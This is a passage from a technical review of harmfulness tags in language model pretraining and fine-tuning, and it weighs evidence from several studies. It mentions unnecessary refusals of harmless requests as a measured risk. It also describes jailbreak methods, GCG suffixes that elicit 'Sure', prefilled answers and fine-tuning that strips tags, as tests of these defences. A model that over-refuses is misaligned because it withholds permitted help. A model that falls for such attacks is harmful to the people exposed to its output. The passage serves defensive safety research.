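Attacks that changed the model's internal activations weakened the channel's steering about as much as they weakened other methods. The channel also requires a new architecture, and for the larger model the labels took up 2.7 terabytes even when compressed. None of the tests steered the model away from abuse, so its usefulness against harmful content is an extrapolation from results on harmless topics.

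### Adding tokens to a trained model

A developer who starts from an existing model has to add special tokens to a vocabulary the model has already learned. The new tokens' initial embeddings need care because many models, including GPT-2, also use a token's embedding to calculate how likely they are to write that token.

The model gives each token a score $s_i$ and a probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$. If all existing tokens scored around −30, a new token with an embedding of zeros would score 0 and get nearly all the probability, so the model would write almost nothing else.

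Korbak and colleagues avoided this when they fine-tuned ordinary models on labelled text. They started "good" and "bad" at the mean of all existing embeddings, plus a little random noise. The score of a new token is then about the mean of the existing scores. With $V$ existing tokens,

$$e^{\bar{s}} \le \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} e^{s_i}$$

so, apart from the noise, each of the two new tokens gets a probability of at most $1/(V+2)$. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which makes that about 0.002 percent. The new tokens start out harmless to the rest of the vocabulary.

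Special tokens also start out almost useless, and the model has to learn that one of them comes before nearly every sentence. Korbak and colleagues saw toxicity rise and general ability fall for about the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, or some 5 million labels at 20 tokens per sentence. That is a small part of their longer run of 1.66 billion tokens, but a third of the shorter one. They also restarted the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates, so the labels may not be the only cause.

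Developers can give a new token a better initial embedding. Castillo and colleagues derived each unit's initial embedding from the features it stood for, so related units began with related embeddings. A developer could similarly start a harmfulness tag at the average of the embeddings for words like "abusive" and "threatening", although nobody seems to have tested this for tags. Labels in plain words need no new embeddings, which makes them attractive for a short fine-tuning run.

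### What a written reason could teach

An invented post reads, "The council wants to close the pool. Typical of those valley people, thieves the lot of them." A bare tag doesn't show whether the problem is the council, the pool, the accusation of theft or the contempt for a group, so the model needs many other tagged and untagged posts to rule out the wrong explanations. Adding the reason "insults a group" identifies the contempt as the problem without those other posts.

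Reasons can also link different kinds of harm. "Insults a group" and "insults a colleague" share a word, so a model might apply what it learns from common insults to rare ones. A reason can also distinguish a newspaper that reports an insult from a writer who makes one. With a bare tag, the model has to learn that distinction from examples.

A wrong reason does more concentrated damage than a wrong tag. Suppose a corpus has a million tagged documents, 20,000 of which really insult a group, and the scorer also flags 5,000 news reports about attacks on minorities. Under a single tag, those reports are 0.5 percent of the examples. If the scorer gives them the reason "insults a group", they are 20 percent of the examples for that reason. A developer who steers the model away from insulting groups would then also steer it away from reporting on their persecution. (The difference is smaller once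 the text is under way, because the context already shows that it is a news report.)

Such mistakes are realistic, as with the scorer that cited self-harm in the article about robotic sunglasses. A bare tag would add one false alarm among many, but a tag with the reason written out would also teach the model something false about the word "self-harm".

The most practical harmfulness tag may be a special token followed by a short reason in plain words. SafeBeam could use the token's probability, the developer could keep users from inserting the token, and the model could learn from the words why the passage was flagged. When the scorer has low confidence in the reason, the developer could include only the token.

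None of these teams tested that combination. A useful experiment would compare three models: one trained with the token alone, one with the token and correct reasons, and one with the token and the same reasons shuffled among the harmful passages. If shuffled reasons worked as well as correct ones, the model would not be learning from their content, and the extra words would be unnecessary.

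## How much of the corpus to label

A developer may want to label only part of the corpus, both because labelling takes work and because a model trained only on labelled text may do badly on the unlabelled text that users type. Such a model may also learn less about recognising harm, because when a "bad" label precedes an abusive thread, the model doesn't have to work out from the words that the thread is harmful.

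The first problem mostly affects schemes that label nearly everything, such as Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" tags. Maini and colleagues tag only flagged passages, so their model still trains on plenty of untagged text. The second problem could affect any label that comes before the text it describes.

### A test with artificial grammars

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the second problem on artificial text whose hidden structure they controlled. They started each text with a single symbol. At each of five levels, they picked one of two sets of replacement rules at random and used it to replace every symbol with two or three others, so a finished text had between 32 and 243 symbols. The hidden structure of a text is the list of these five choices, which give $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars.

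The researchers trained small models with 0, 1, 3 or 5 of these choices written as labels before the text, and filled the remaining places with a placeholder token. Even in the runs with labels, half of the texts had only placeholders. The loss covered the text but not the labels.

The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a text, with placeholders instead of labels, and checked whether it completed the text grammatically. The table gives the percentage of grammatical completions by prompt length.

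| Choices revealed in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

With a five-token prompt, the models that had seen three or five choices in training failed almost completely. With 25 tokens, they did as well as or better than the model trained without labels.

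Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the mixture equation for ordinary pretraining. Labelled text trains the model on $p(x \mid c, f)$, how a text continues given its labels, but not on $p(f \mid c)$, inferring the labels from the prompt. The model needs both when the labels are missing. A long prompt makes the labels easy to infer, so the model benefits from its better $p(x \mid c, f)$. After a short prompt, the poor inference hurts more than the better $p(x \mid c, f)$ helps.

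To check this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the hidden choices from the models' activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five choices revealed, but did clearly better than chance on the model trained without labels. By 50 tokens, this difference had largely disappeared.

The zeros in the table probably exaggerate the damage. Next-token loss without labels was almost the same for every model, even early in the text. At position five it was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with all five. Models that predict the next token equally well should not differ so much in what they write. One possible explanation is that the models always wrote the most probable token, so a tiny difference in probability could change a whole completion. The one-token column fits this, since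 five runs would average 20 percent with a standard deviation of 40 points if one was entirely right and four entirely wrong. The classifier results are better evidence that labels can weaken inference from short prompts.

### What this suggests for harmfulness tags

The grammar experiment contained no harmful text, so applying it to harmfulness tags is an inference. A yes-or-no harm label is most like the second row of the table, where the labels revealed one of five choices and did hardly any damage. If the harm label flags 5 percent of documents, it holds 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for that choice. Labels that give the kind of harm, its severity and a reason are more like the bottom rows, so the risk should grow with the detail in the label.

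How much a prompt reveals about harm matters more than its length, which is only a rough guide. "Those people are vermin" reveals a lot in four words. "How do I open a locked car?" could come from a breakdown service's website or a thieves' forum. Users type many short, ambiguous requests like this, and a model trained on detailed labels might be slower to pick up the weak signs of harm in them.

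Poor inference could make a model less abusive. In the invented hostile opening from earlier, 95 percent of passages are "bad", and abuse follows 60 percent of the "bad" passages and 1 percent of the rest. Without a label, the correct probability of abuse is about 57 percent. A model that ignored the opening and assumed that 5 percent of passages are "bad", as in the corpus as a whole, would estimate about 4 percent. It would write less abuse, but it would also fail to detect that the conversation had turned hostile.

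Tags scattered through harmful text and included in the loss should carry less of this risk than a label at the start, because they train the model to infer harm from the words so far. The grammar models, by contrast, never had to predict their labels.

Two studies of real web text broadly agree with the grammar results, although their labels described quality, topic and source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with labels in front of the text and tested them without labels. The table shows their average accuracy on nine tests.

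| Label in training | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |

All three kinds of label look better with the longer prompts. However, most of the loss from quality scores comes from two tests, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande. Worked examples also show the model what form an answer should take, so prompt length may not be the only cause.

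In *Beyond URLs*, a later study by Fan and colleagues, classifiers for topic, quality and author were all least accurate on the ordinary model, so labels don't generally stop a model from learning such things. But the classifiers used activations after up to 100 tokens of text, and by then the grammar models had caught up too. A developer would have to repeat this test for harm after 5 or 10 tokens to find out whether harmfulness tags weaken early recognition.

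### Leaving out a random share of the labels

Label dropout is the simplest way to prepare a model for unlabelled text. Korbak and colleagues left the label off 1 percent of sentences, or about 1.7 million at 20 tokens per sentence. They report that this slightly improved general ability, measured as distance from GPT-3, and made the output negligibly worse in toxicity and the other properties they scored. They don't give figures for either effect.

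Korbak and colleagues suspect that text without labels was too unfamiliar to a model trained only on labelled sentences. Their measure of ability is sensitive to this unfamiliarity, because they put "good" in front of each GPT-3 text but no labels between its sentences. Part of the improvement may therefore come from how they measured ability, although a chatbot would face the same mismatch.

Dropping labels from single sentences prepares a model for an occasional missing label but hardly at all for a whole conversation without labels. If 1 percent of sentences lose their labels at random, two given neighbouring sentences will both lack one only once in 10,000 times, and ten in a row almost never will. A developer who expects users to type unlabelled text should leave the labels off some whole documents.

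Fan and colleagues left the label off 10 percent of the text in both of their studies. They wrapped each label in two special tokens and kept the empty wrapper where they left the label out. Adding empty wrappers to an otherwise ordinary corpus did not change average accuracy, which stayed at 46.7 percent.

None of these experiments compares several dropout rates. In the grammar experiment, half of the texts had no labels, yet the models were still worse at inferring the hidden structure from short prompts. Dropout keeps a model usable without labels, but even at a high rate it may not restore everything the model would have learned from unlabelled text alone.

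Dropout has another use, which *URLs Help, Topics Guide* demonstrates. Because the model can predict with and without a label, a developer can exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. If $s_\varnothing$ is a token's score without the label and $s_f$ its score with the label, the model samples from

$$s = s_\varnothing + \gamma\,(s_f - s_\varnothing)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary generation after the label, and a higher $\gamma$ strengthens the label's effect. In the invented example of the new neighbours, abuse followed a neutral opening 10 percent of the time without a label and 1 percent of the time after "good". If we treat abuse or no abuse as a single choice, $\gamma = 1.5$ would lower the rate to about 0.3 percent. The developer has to run the model twice for every token. Fan and colleagues used this setting on prompts about health and history, so its effect on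 harmful text is untested.

### Removing the labels at the end of training

MeCo, the method from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, uses unlabelled text only in a cooldown at the end of training. The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. For the first 90 percent of training, each document had its web address in front. For the last 10 percent, the model trained on new documents without addresses, while the learning rate continued on its original schedule.

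The researchers compared this schedule with three others. They tested all four models without addresses, on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses on every document | 50.3 |
| Addresses on a random 90 percent | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90 percent of training, then none | 56.7 |

Labelling every document lowered the average test score by 5.4 points, mostly because of two tests. Accuracy fell from 64.8 to 37.2 percent on CommonsenseQA and from 42.7 to 28.8 percent, not far above guessing, on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. Both ways of adding 10 percent unlabelled text eliminated the drop.

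A longer cooldown didn't help much. The average was 56.8 with 20 percent of training unlabelled and 56.2 with 30 percent. The cooldown's lead over random dropout is also small, and it comes from a single training run per model. Repeating the last tenth of ordinary training on three different sets of text changed the average by only about 0.1 points, but this leaves out any variation from the first nine tenths.

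MeCo's main result is that it needed 33 percent less data to reach 56.7 percent, the score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 and 8 billion. MeCo did not improve the prediction of held-out text, which fits the finding from the grammars that labels hardly change the average loss when they are missing at test time.

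*URLs Help, Topics Guide* did not reproduce MeCo's gain. With five worked examples, its MeCo model and ordinary training both scored 46.7 percent. Without examples, the MeCo model scored 46.2 percent and ordinary training scored 46.7 percent. Differences in the corpus and testing software may explain the disagreement.

Full coverage does not always do as much damage as it did in the MeCo experiment. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models on news articles that all began with their web address, country and continent. Without these labels at test time, the models trained on a single continent still predicted articles from that continent better than models trained without labels. Predicting news articles is closer to the training task than answering exam questions is, so it may depend less on the missing labels.

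For harmfulness tags, a cooldown on unfiltered text would end training with untagged abuse, and the model would learn to imitate it without predicting the tag that SafeBeam needs. A developer could avoid this by limiting the cooldown to text that the scorer rated harmless, but the model might still forget some of what it learned about the tag. Random dropout at least keeps tagged harmful text in training until the end.

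A MeCo model also needs a cooldown before anyone can test it fairly. To plot progress during training, the researchers ran a separate cooldown of 16 billion tokens for each later point. With label dropout, any intermediate checkpoint can work without labels.

### Labelling a chosen subset

Unlike web addresses, which come with the corpus, harmfulness scores have to be produced. The MeCo researchers also tried topic labels written by an eight-billion-parameter language model. Writing these took about 1,500 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Training their three-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text took about 3,100 GPU hours, so the same labels would have increased the total compute by only about half. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that annotating its whole pretraining corpus took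 about three days on eight GPUs, or 576 GPU hours, and points out that this figure doesn't depend on the size of the trained model. Reducing the amount of labeling therefore matters most when the model is small or the annotations are elaborate.

Cui and colleagues tested whether labeling a subset of the corpus is enough, using quality labels. They compared labeling all documents with labeling only mathematics and code from two sources, which made up about 15 percent of the data.

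| Documents with labels | Average | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 |
| All | 53.2 | 68.5 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 56.4 |
| Chosen subset | 53.1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 60.0 |

The two ways of labelling look equal on the eight-test average only because of GSM8K, whose training questions were in the corpus. On the other seven tests, labelling only the subset averaged 54.7 percent and full labelling averaged 51.1. Cui and colleagues suggest that the quality scores are noisier on ordinary web pages, so labelling those pages dilutes the signal. In a model trained from scratch, labelling the subset also raised the average, from 43.1 to 48.7 percent.

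There may be another reason why the subset did so well on mathematics and code. If only those documents have labels, any label, even "low", signals that mathematics or code follows, and putting a label in front of a test question would help for that reason alone. Harmfulness tags would have a similar problem. If a developer labelled only forum posts, both "good" and "bad" would come to mean "forum post", and a model asked for "good" text would start to write more like a forum post.

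The developer can avoid this by choosing at random which documents to label within each rating. Suppose the scorer rates the whole corpus, and the developer then labels a random tenth of the documents rated harmless and a random half of those rated harmful. The text that follows each label is still a representative sample of the text with that rating, so the labels mean the same as they would if every document were labeled, though the model has fewer labeled examples to learn from.

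Minder and colleagues chose their documents in nearly this way, except that they annotated all the harmful ones. When they checked 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, only 2.7 percent were severe and 61 percent were benign. Typical mistakes were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. When only a tenth of the documents in a corpus are annotated, choosing them by score makes such pages a much larger share of the annotated text than of the whole corpus.

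Google's PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023, is an early example of tagging only part of the corpus for harm. Its developers added control tokens for toxicity to a small fraction of the pretraining data.

The number of labelled examples a model needs also depends on the form of the label. Mukherjee and colleagues tested models on questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census. They counted how often a model's preference moved to the right answer when they changed the country named in the prompt. A three-billion-parameter model trained with country labels did this in 24.1 percent of cases, and one trained without them did so in 21.4 percent. The model trained without labels had still learned the names of countries from ordinary text, whereas a new special token would get all its meaning from the labelled subset.

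### What a missing tag means

With a single warning tag and partial coverage, a passage can lack the tag because the scorer found it harmless or because nobody checked it. Suppose 5 percent of the corpus is harmful, the scorer makes no mistakes, and the developer checks a random share $c$ of the documents. The harmful share of the untagged text is then

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-c)}{1 - 0.05\,c}$$

| Share of documents checked | Harmful share of untagged text |
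|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

When a developer checks only a tenth of the corpus, untagged text is almost as harmful as the whole corpus. The model still learns what the tag means, but omitting the tag from a prompt no longer signals that the output should be harmless.

Unchecked text also weakens SafeBeam. If the developer checks 90 percent of documents, even the most obviously harmful passage has a 10 percent chance of having no tags, so the model can never put the odds that a passage is tagged above 9 to 1. With an insertion rate of 5 percent, an ideal model would give the tag a probability of at most about 0.25 percent after 100 untagged tokens. With odds of 99 to 1, that limit would be 1.8 percent. Dropping 10 percent of the tags on purpose would have the same effect as leaving 10 percent of documents unchecked.

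A third state, "unchecked", solves both problems. The developer puts an "unchecked" token at the start of every document that didn't go through the scorer, and at the start of each piece if training splits the document. Text without any token has therefore passed the check, and the model can learn to associate untagged harmful passages with the "unchecked" token. When the developer leaves that token out during generation, the model by default writes text like the passages the scorer found harmless. Label dropout can use the same token to mark documents whose tags were dropped, so that a harmful document without its tags never looks like a safe one.

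With "good" and "bad" labels, unchecked text can be left unlabeled, so it needs no third token. But the unchecked text includes abuse, which makes the model's default output worse, so the developer has to supply "good" every time.

One MeCo experiment used an explicit third state for web addresses. It kept only the most common addresses, which covered 42 percent of the text, and put "unknown" in front of the remaining text. Average accuracy was 56.4 percent, compared with 56.7 with all addresses and 55.7 with none, so the model kept most of the benefit with less than half of the text labeled. The experiment didn't test the same partial coverage without the word "unknown", and nobody seems to have made that comparison for harmfulness tags.

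For harm, the sensible default is to run a lightweight scorer over the whole corpus, because finding the harmful documents requires that anyway. The developer can then limit annotations that take more work to a random sample of the documents with each label. The "unchecked" token is most useful for documents that can't be scored reliably, such as those in languages the scorer wasn't trained on or those with scores close to the threshold.

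## When in training to introduce the tags

A developer can introduce tags at the start of pretraining, partway through, or only in post-training. Starting early gives the model more tagged text to learn from. Starting later lets it learn general language and knowledge first, and leaves the developer less harmful text to rewrite. The text the model reads before the tags begin also matters, because any harmful text in it is untagged.

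### Safe text first, then tags

Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and varied when they introduced the tags. Training began with only text that the scorer had rated safe, then switched to a mix that included scattered tags, rephrased harmful text, refusals and moral education, all taken from Maini and colleagues' recipe. The switch came after 0 percent (no safe-only phase), 20 percent or 60 percent of the tokens, or never. All the models then had the same instruction training.

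The researchers generated answers both with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, which picked each token from the ten most probable. They plot the attack success rates but don't list the values. The table gives the safest starting point in each test.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20 or 60 percent | 0 |
| After instruction training | 20 or 60 percent | 0 |
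| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20 percent | 0 |
| Harmful requests with an adversarial suffix | No clear difference | 20 or 60 percent |

The timing of the tags mattered most after the mathematics fine-tuning. After instruction training there was little left to improve, since that chart's scale only goes up to 6 percent.

Even the latest start gave SafeBeam plenty of tags, although it makes sense that more tagged text would help. If the scorer flagged 5 percent of the text, the last 240 billion tokens would contain 12 billion flagged tokens and, at a 5 percent insertion rate, about 600 million tags. A model could easily learn what the tag means from that many examples. Starting early may help because the model organises more of its knowledge around the distinction between flagged and unflagged text while it is still learning the basics, but the attack results don't test this.

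SafeBeam usually works better when the tags are introduced early, but adversarial suffixes are the exception. Sam and colleagues generated the suffixes with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that makes a particular model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". With SafeBeam, the models that switched at 20 or 60 percent resisted these attacks much better than the model with tags from the start. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. The search optimised only for "Sure", so an attacker who knew about SafeBeam might do better against all the models by searching for a suffix that also lowers the tag's probability.

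### General ability and unnecessary refusals

Sam and colleagues' results don't support the worry that introducing safety data too early makes a model less capable. The table shows average accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Start of tags and other safety data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 37.2% |
| 20 percent | 36.7% |
| 60 percent | 35.6% |
| Never | 36.1% |

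Introducing the tags earliest worked best, but the whole range is only 1.6 points. Introducing them at 60 percent of training did slightly worse than never introducing them. Small differences between training runs could produce this pattern.

To check for unnecessary refusals, Sam and colleagues gave the models 300 harmless requests from Alpaca, an instruction dataset. With ordinary sampling, models that saw the tags earlier in training complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often but gave more helpful answers when they complied. The researchers suggest that a model learns the tag better when it is introduced early, so the continuations that pass SafeBeam's check are of higher quality.

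Alpaca is an easy test of whether a model refuses harmless requests, because few of its requests sound dangerous. A model would be more likely to refuse a question about killing a frozen computer process or about the symptoms of an overdose. The results show that early tags don't make a model refuse everyday requests much more often, but the increase could be larger for borderline requests.

### Timing or the amount of safety data

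Changing the starting point also changes how much safety data the model sees. If the mix stays the same after the switch, the model sees 600 billion tokens of safety data with a start at 0 percent of training, 480 billion at 20 percent, and 240 billion at 60 percent. The earliest start therefore provides two and a half times as much safety data as the latest.

Sam and colleagues reply that the effects are not monotonic in the amount of data. If only the amount mattered, a start at 0 should always be the safest, and with ordinary sampling it wasn't. This is a fair answer to the claim that amount explains everything, but it doesn't show how much of the result comes from timing. More safety data and a safe-only phase might both help, and a start at 20 percent would then be a good compromise between them. The reply is weaker for SafeBeam, since in three of the four tests the start with the most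 tagged text was also the safest.

A cleaner experiment would keep the number of safety-mix tokens fixed. One model would get 240 billion of them in the last 40 percent of training, and another would get the same number spread evenly over the whole run. Any difference between the models would then come from timing.

The experiment also tested only one model size. The error bands for ordinary sampling come from five sampling seeds, so they leave out variation between training runs. Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, since each model took six to seven days to train on 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or roughly 5,000 GPU hours. All the models that got tags kept getting them until the end of pretraining, so the study doesn't test an early start followed by a cooldown without labels, as in MeCo.

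### Whether the tags caused the improvement

The tags started at the same time as the rephrased text, refusals and moral education, so any of the four could explain a better result for one starting point. Sam and colleagues also trained untagged models on the same rewritten data, which would isolate the effect of the tags, but they don't report attack success rates for those models.

These runs therefore can't isolate the effect of tags on the model's behaviour. Measuring the attack success rates of the untagged models under ordinary sampling would mostly solve this problem and would require no new pretraining. If those rates matched the tagged models' rates at every starting point, tags would not explain the benefit of starting at 20 percent.

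For now, it is reasonable for a developer who plans to use SafeBeam to tag from the beginning. For ordinary sampling, training only on safe text for the first fifth of pretraining looks at least as good. The developer still has to score the early text to know that it is safe, but has somewhat less text to rewrite.

### Labels in the last half or last tenth of training

An older experiment seems to favour introducing tags at the start of pretraining. Korbak and colleagues compared models trained with "good" and "bad" labels from the start with models that switched from ordinary to labelled text after 50 or 90 percent of pretraining. All the models saw the same text in the same order.

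Using labels from the start of training gave better scores for toxicity, personal information and Python style. The paper gives exact figures only for personal information. The table converts these figures to the number of items, such as names or phone numbers, that the detector found per 1,000 characters of generated text.

| Text with labels | Personal items per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| All of training | 1.3 |
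| Last 50 percent | 1.8 |
| Last 10 percent | 2.3 |

Korbak and colleagues describe labels from the start as two to three times as effective as labels on only the last tenth of training, but these figures give a ratio of about 1.8. The difference was larger under attack. The model trained with labels from the start leaked as much after ten rounds of automated prompt search as a model with late labels did after one.

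This comparison also mixes timing with amount, because the late models saw only a half or a tenth as many labels. The restarted learning-rate schedule may also have hurt their performance. But even a tenth of training is a lot for a late intervention. The fine-tuning projects that Korbak and colleagues cite used between 0.1 and 1.6 percent of the training budget for fine-tuning, so labels added at that stage would cover even less text.

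The results need not conflict with those of Sam and colleagues. Before the labels began, the model in the older experiment trained on ordinary web text, including any abuse in it, while the model in the newer one trained only on safe text. If labels are introduced late in training on unfiltered text, the model first learns to imitate abuse and then has to learn when not to.

If a developer uses a single warning tag and introduces it late, after training on unfiltered text, the harmful text in that earlier data goes untagged, as some does when labels cover only part of the data, although the model may partly forget what it read early on. A developer who wants to start late should therefore filter the text that comes before the tags.

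### Tags only in instruction training

Adding tags in post-training is much cheaper, and it is the only option for someone who starts with a finished model. But Maini and colleagues found that, after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8 percent of the time with tags in pretraining and about 30 percent of the time with tags only in instruction training. They conclude that tags have to be part of pretraining for their effect to last.

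The comparison is probably confounded. Maini and colleagues say the model with late tags had "standard pretraining", their name elsewhere for training on raw web text. The figure of about 8 percent matches the model trained with the complete recipe, which included rephrased text, refusals and moral education. The model with late tags therefore appears to have lacked all of that data, as well as the early tags.

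The other results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Without SafeBeam, the rate after mathematics fine-tuning was 38.8 percent for ordinary pretraining and 23.0 percent for safety pretraining. If the rewritten data had lowered the late-tag model's rate by the same 15.8 points, the rate would have been about 14 percent instead of 30, or about 18 percent if the data had lowered it by the same proportion. Early tags would then account for roughly 6 to 10 of the 22 points between the two models, and the rewritten data for the rest.

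These estimates assume that the researchers used SafeBeam for both models, which they don't specify. If the late-tag model used ordinary sampling, part of the difference comes from the decoding method. The fair comparison would then be with the safety-pretrained model without SafeBeam, at 23.0 percent, and the gap would shrink to about 7 points before any correction for the rewritten data.

The missing test would use a model pretrained on the rewritten data without tags, and introduce the tags only in instruction training. Sam and colleagues could run it on the models they have already pretrained without tags. They say fine-tuning takes about four hours on four H100s, so the test would take around 16 GPU hours, compared with 5,000 for a new pretraining run.

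### Red flag tokens and refusal tokens

Other researchers designed special tokens for fine-tuning from the outset. The red flag token of Xhonneux and colleagues is the most similar to a harmfulness tag. Their chat models had already learned a good deal about harm, so fine-tuning only had to connect that knowledge to a single output, which takes far less data than pretraining.

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which each answer in the fine-tuning data begins with a token that identifies it as a refusal or an ordinary response. When responding to a user, the model assigns a probability to the refusal token, and the developer can set how high that probability must be before the model refuses. The same trained model can therefore be strict in a children's app and more permissive in a tool for security researchers.

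A refusal token appears once, before the answer, so an attacker who writes the first words of the answer can bypass it. A red flag can still appear later, when the answer has become harmful. But by then the model has written some harmful text, which the developer has to hold back from the user until the check is complete.

Refusal tokens are better suited to post-training, because most web pages aren't answers to requests and contain nothing to refuse. Harmfulness tags can describe any text, so they could be introduced in either pretraining or fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues present their tag as an extension to pretraining of fine-tuning methods such as red flag and refusal tokens, and call the fine-tuned versions brittle. Their evidence is the comparison of 8 with 30 percent, which used their own tag and didn't directly test either of those methods.

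### Keeping the tag's meaning in post-training

Even a tag that the model learned well in pretraining can fade if it never appears again. Let $s$ be the score the model gives the tag at some position and $p$ the resulting probability. The slope of the next-token loss $L$ with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \begin{cases} p - 1 & \text{if the next token is the tag} \\ p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

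Training moves the tag's score in the direction opposite to the slope of the loss. If a share $r$ of similar positions have a tag, the average slope is $p - r$, where $p$ is the tag's predicted probability, so the probability settles at $r$. In instruction data without tags, $r$ is zero, so training at every position lowers the tag's probability.

The push is proportional to $p$, so it is strongest where the tag's probability is highest. Suppose that probability is 0.05 in a harmful answer and 0.00001 in a mathematics solution. One untagged token of the harmful answer then pushes the score down 5,000 times as hard as one token of the solution. Fine-tuning on mathematics should therefore do little direct damage to the tag, though it can affect the tag indirectly through the weights that all predictions share. This fits the 8.3 percent that Maini and colleagues measured with SafeBeam after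 mathematics fine-tuning, but other explanations fit it too.

If the instruction data contains only good answers, the model learns a new format, a user's request followed by a reply, without seeing any tagged replies. It may carry the tag over from web pages, or it may learn that replies don't have tags.

Maini and colleagues therefore added tagged completions from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, to the instruction data, at a reported share of 10 percent. Apart from the late-tag model in the comparison above, they did this only for models pretrained with tags. They don't report what happens without these examples, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

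If the developer scatters tags through harmful replies, as in pretraining, and computes the loss on every word, this trains the model to begin harmful replies without a warning tag. The developer could avoid this by computing the loss only on the tags and the harmless replies.

Labels that come before the text need contrasting examples too. If every reply in the instruction data starts with "good", the label distinguishes nothing, and training on that data doesn't teach the model to keep using it. Including some replies labelled "bad" would preserve the difference, but with the same risk.

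Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, matched pretraining and instruction training most closely. They split pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words and put a short verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the kind of harm. After an unsafe segment they also added the end-of-text token, so that the model would learn to stop there. In instruction training, they began each reply with a verdict on the user's request and put the same verdicts as before after each segment of the reply. Every reply therefore gives the model more practice, in the same format, at the task it learned in pretraining, including on harmless text.

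A 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained this way on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Compared with an ordinary model that had safety examples in its instruction training but no verdicts, it was more robust to adversarial suffixes, to attackers who write the start of the reply, and to both harmless and hostile fine-tuning.

A smaller experiment shows the size of the effect more clearly. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, where the only harmful answers are those that name a drug for causing a chosen injury. They removed all such answers from the pretraining text of a 135-million-parameter model. After fine-tuning on harmless data, attacks still succeeded 43.2 percent of the time, because the model could work out the answers from statements about side effects. With verdicts added to the same text and to the instruction data, the rate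 was 2.2 percent. Because the verdicts were added at both stages, this result supports using them throughout training but doesn't show that the pretraining verdicts caused the drop.

The tags' effect is harder to preserve when customers fine-tune the model, because their data will rarely contain tags. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' behalf could mix a few tagged examples into every run. Once the weights are public, the company can't control how others fine-tune the model, and anyone can train it to ignore the tags.

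## Testing which concept of harm the model learned

A tagged corpus marks passages without defining harm, so several quite different rules could predict which passages are tagged. If most flagged passages contain swearing, come from the same few forums and attack somebody, then each of these features predicts the tag well. A topic such as immigration, or a dialect that the scorer tends to flag, might also predict it. These rules give different predictions mainly on unusual text, such as a politely worded fraud or a quoted insult.

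### Why a simple rule can win

A simple cue often provides most of the possible reduction in loss. Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents in which a perfect scorer flags the 50,000 that promote harm. Rude words appear in 45,000 of those and in 10,000 harmless documents. Before the model knows anything about a document, the entropy of whether it is flagged is 0.286 bits. If the model checks only for rude words, the remaining entropy is

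$$0.055\,h(0.82) + 0.945\,h(0.0053) \approx 0.083 \text{ bits}$$

where $h$ is again the entropy of a yes-or-no question. The word check therefore provides 71 percent of the information, even though the scorer ignored rude words. To get the rest, the model has to recognise 5,000 politely harmful documents and 10,000 rude but harmless ones, which takes a much more complicated rule. A large model with enough training may well learn it, but a small model might not get past the word check.

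The scorer can also cause the problem. If it marks text as harmful because of swearing, a model that reproduces its labels perfectly will have learned the wrong concept. Running the scorer and the model on the same test texts helps to tell these two faults apart. If only the model gets them wrong, it needs more training examples that the rules would label differently. If both do, the developer needs a better scorer.

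### A classifier on the final layer

Sam and colleagues tested how tags change a model's internal representation of harm. They ran web texts through each model and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token. They trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that uses only a weighted sum of the activations, on 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts. They measured the probe's AUC on a separate balanced set. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe text higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

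The AUC was highest for the model that had tags from the start of pretraining. Among models with the same kinds of rewritten data but no tags, an earlier start raised the AUC only slightly. The paper describes the difference with tags as more pronounced, but it plots the AUC values without listing them.

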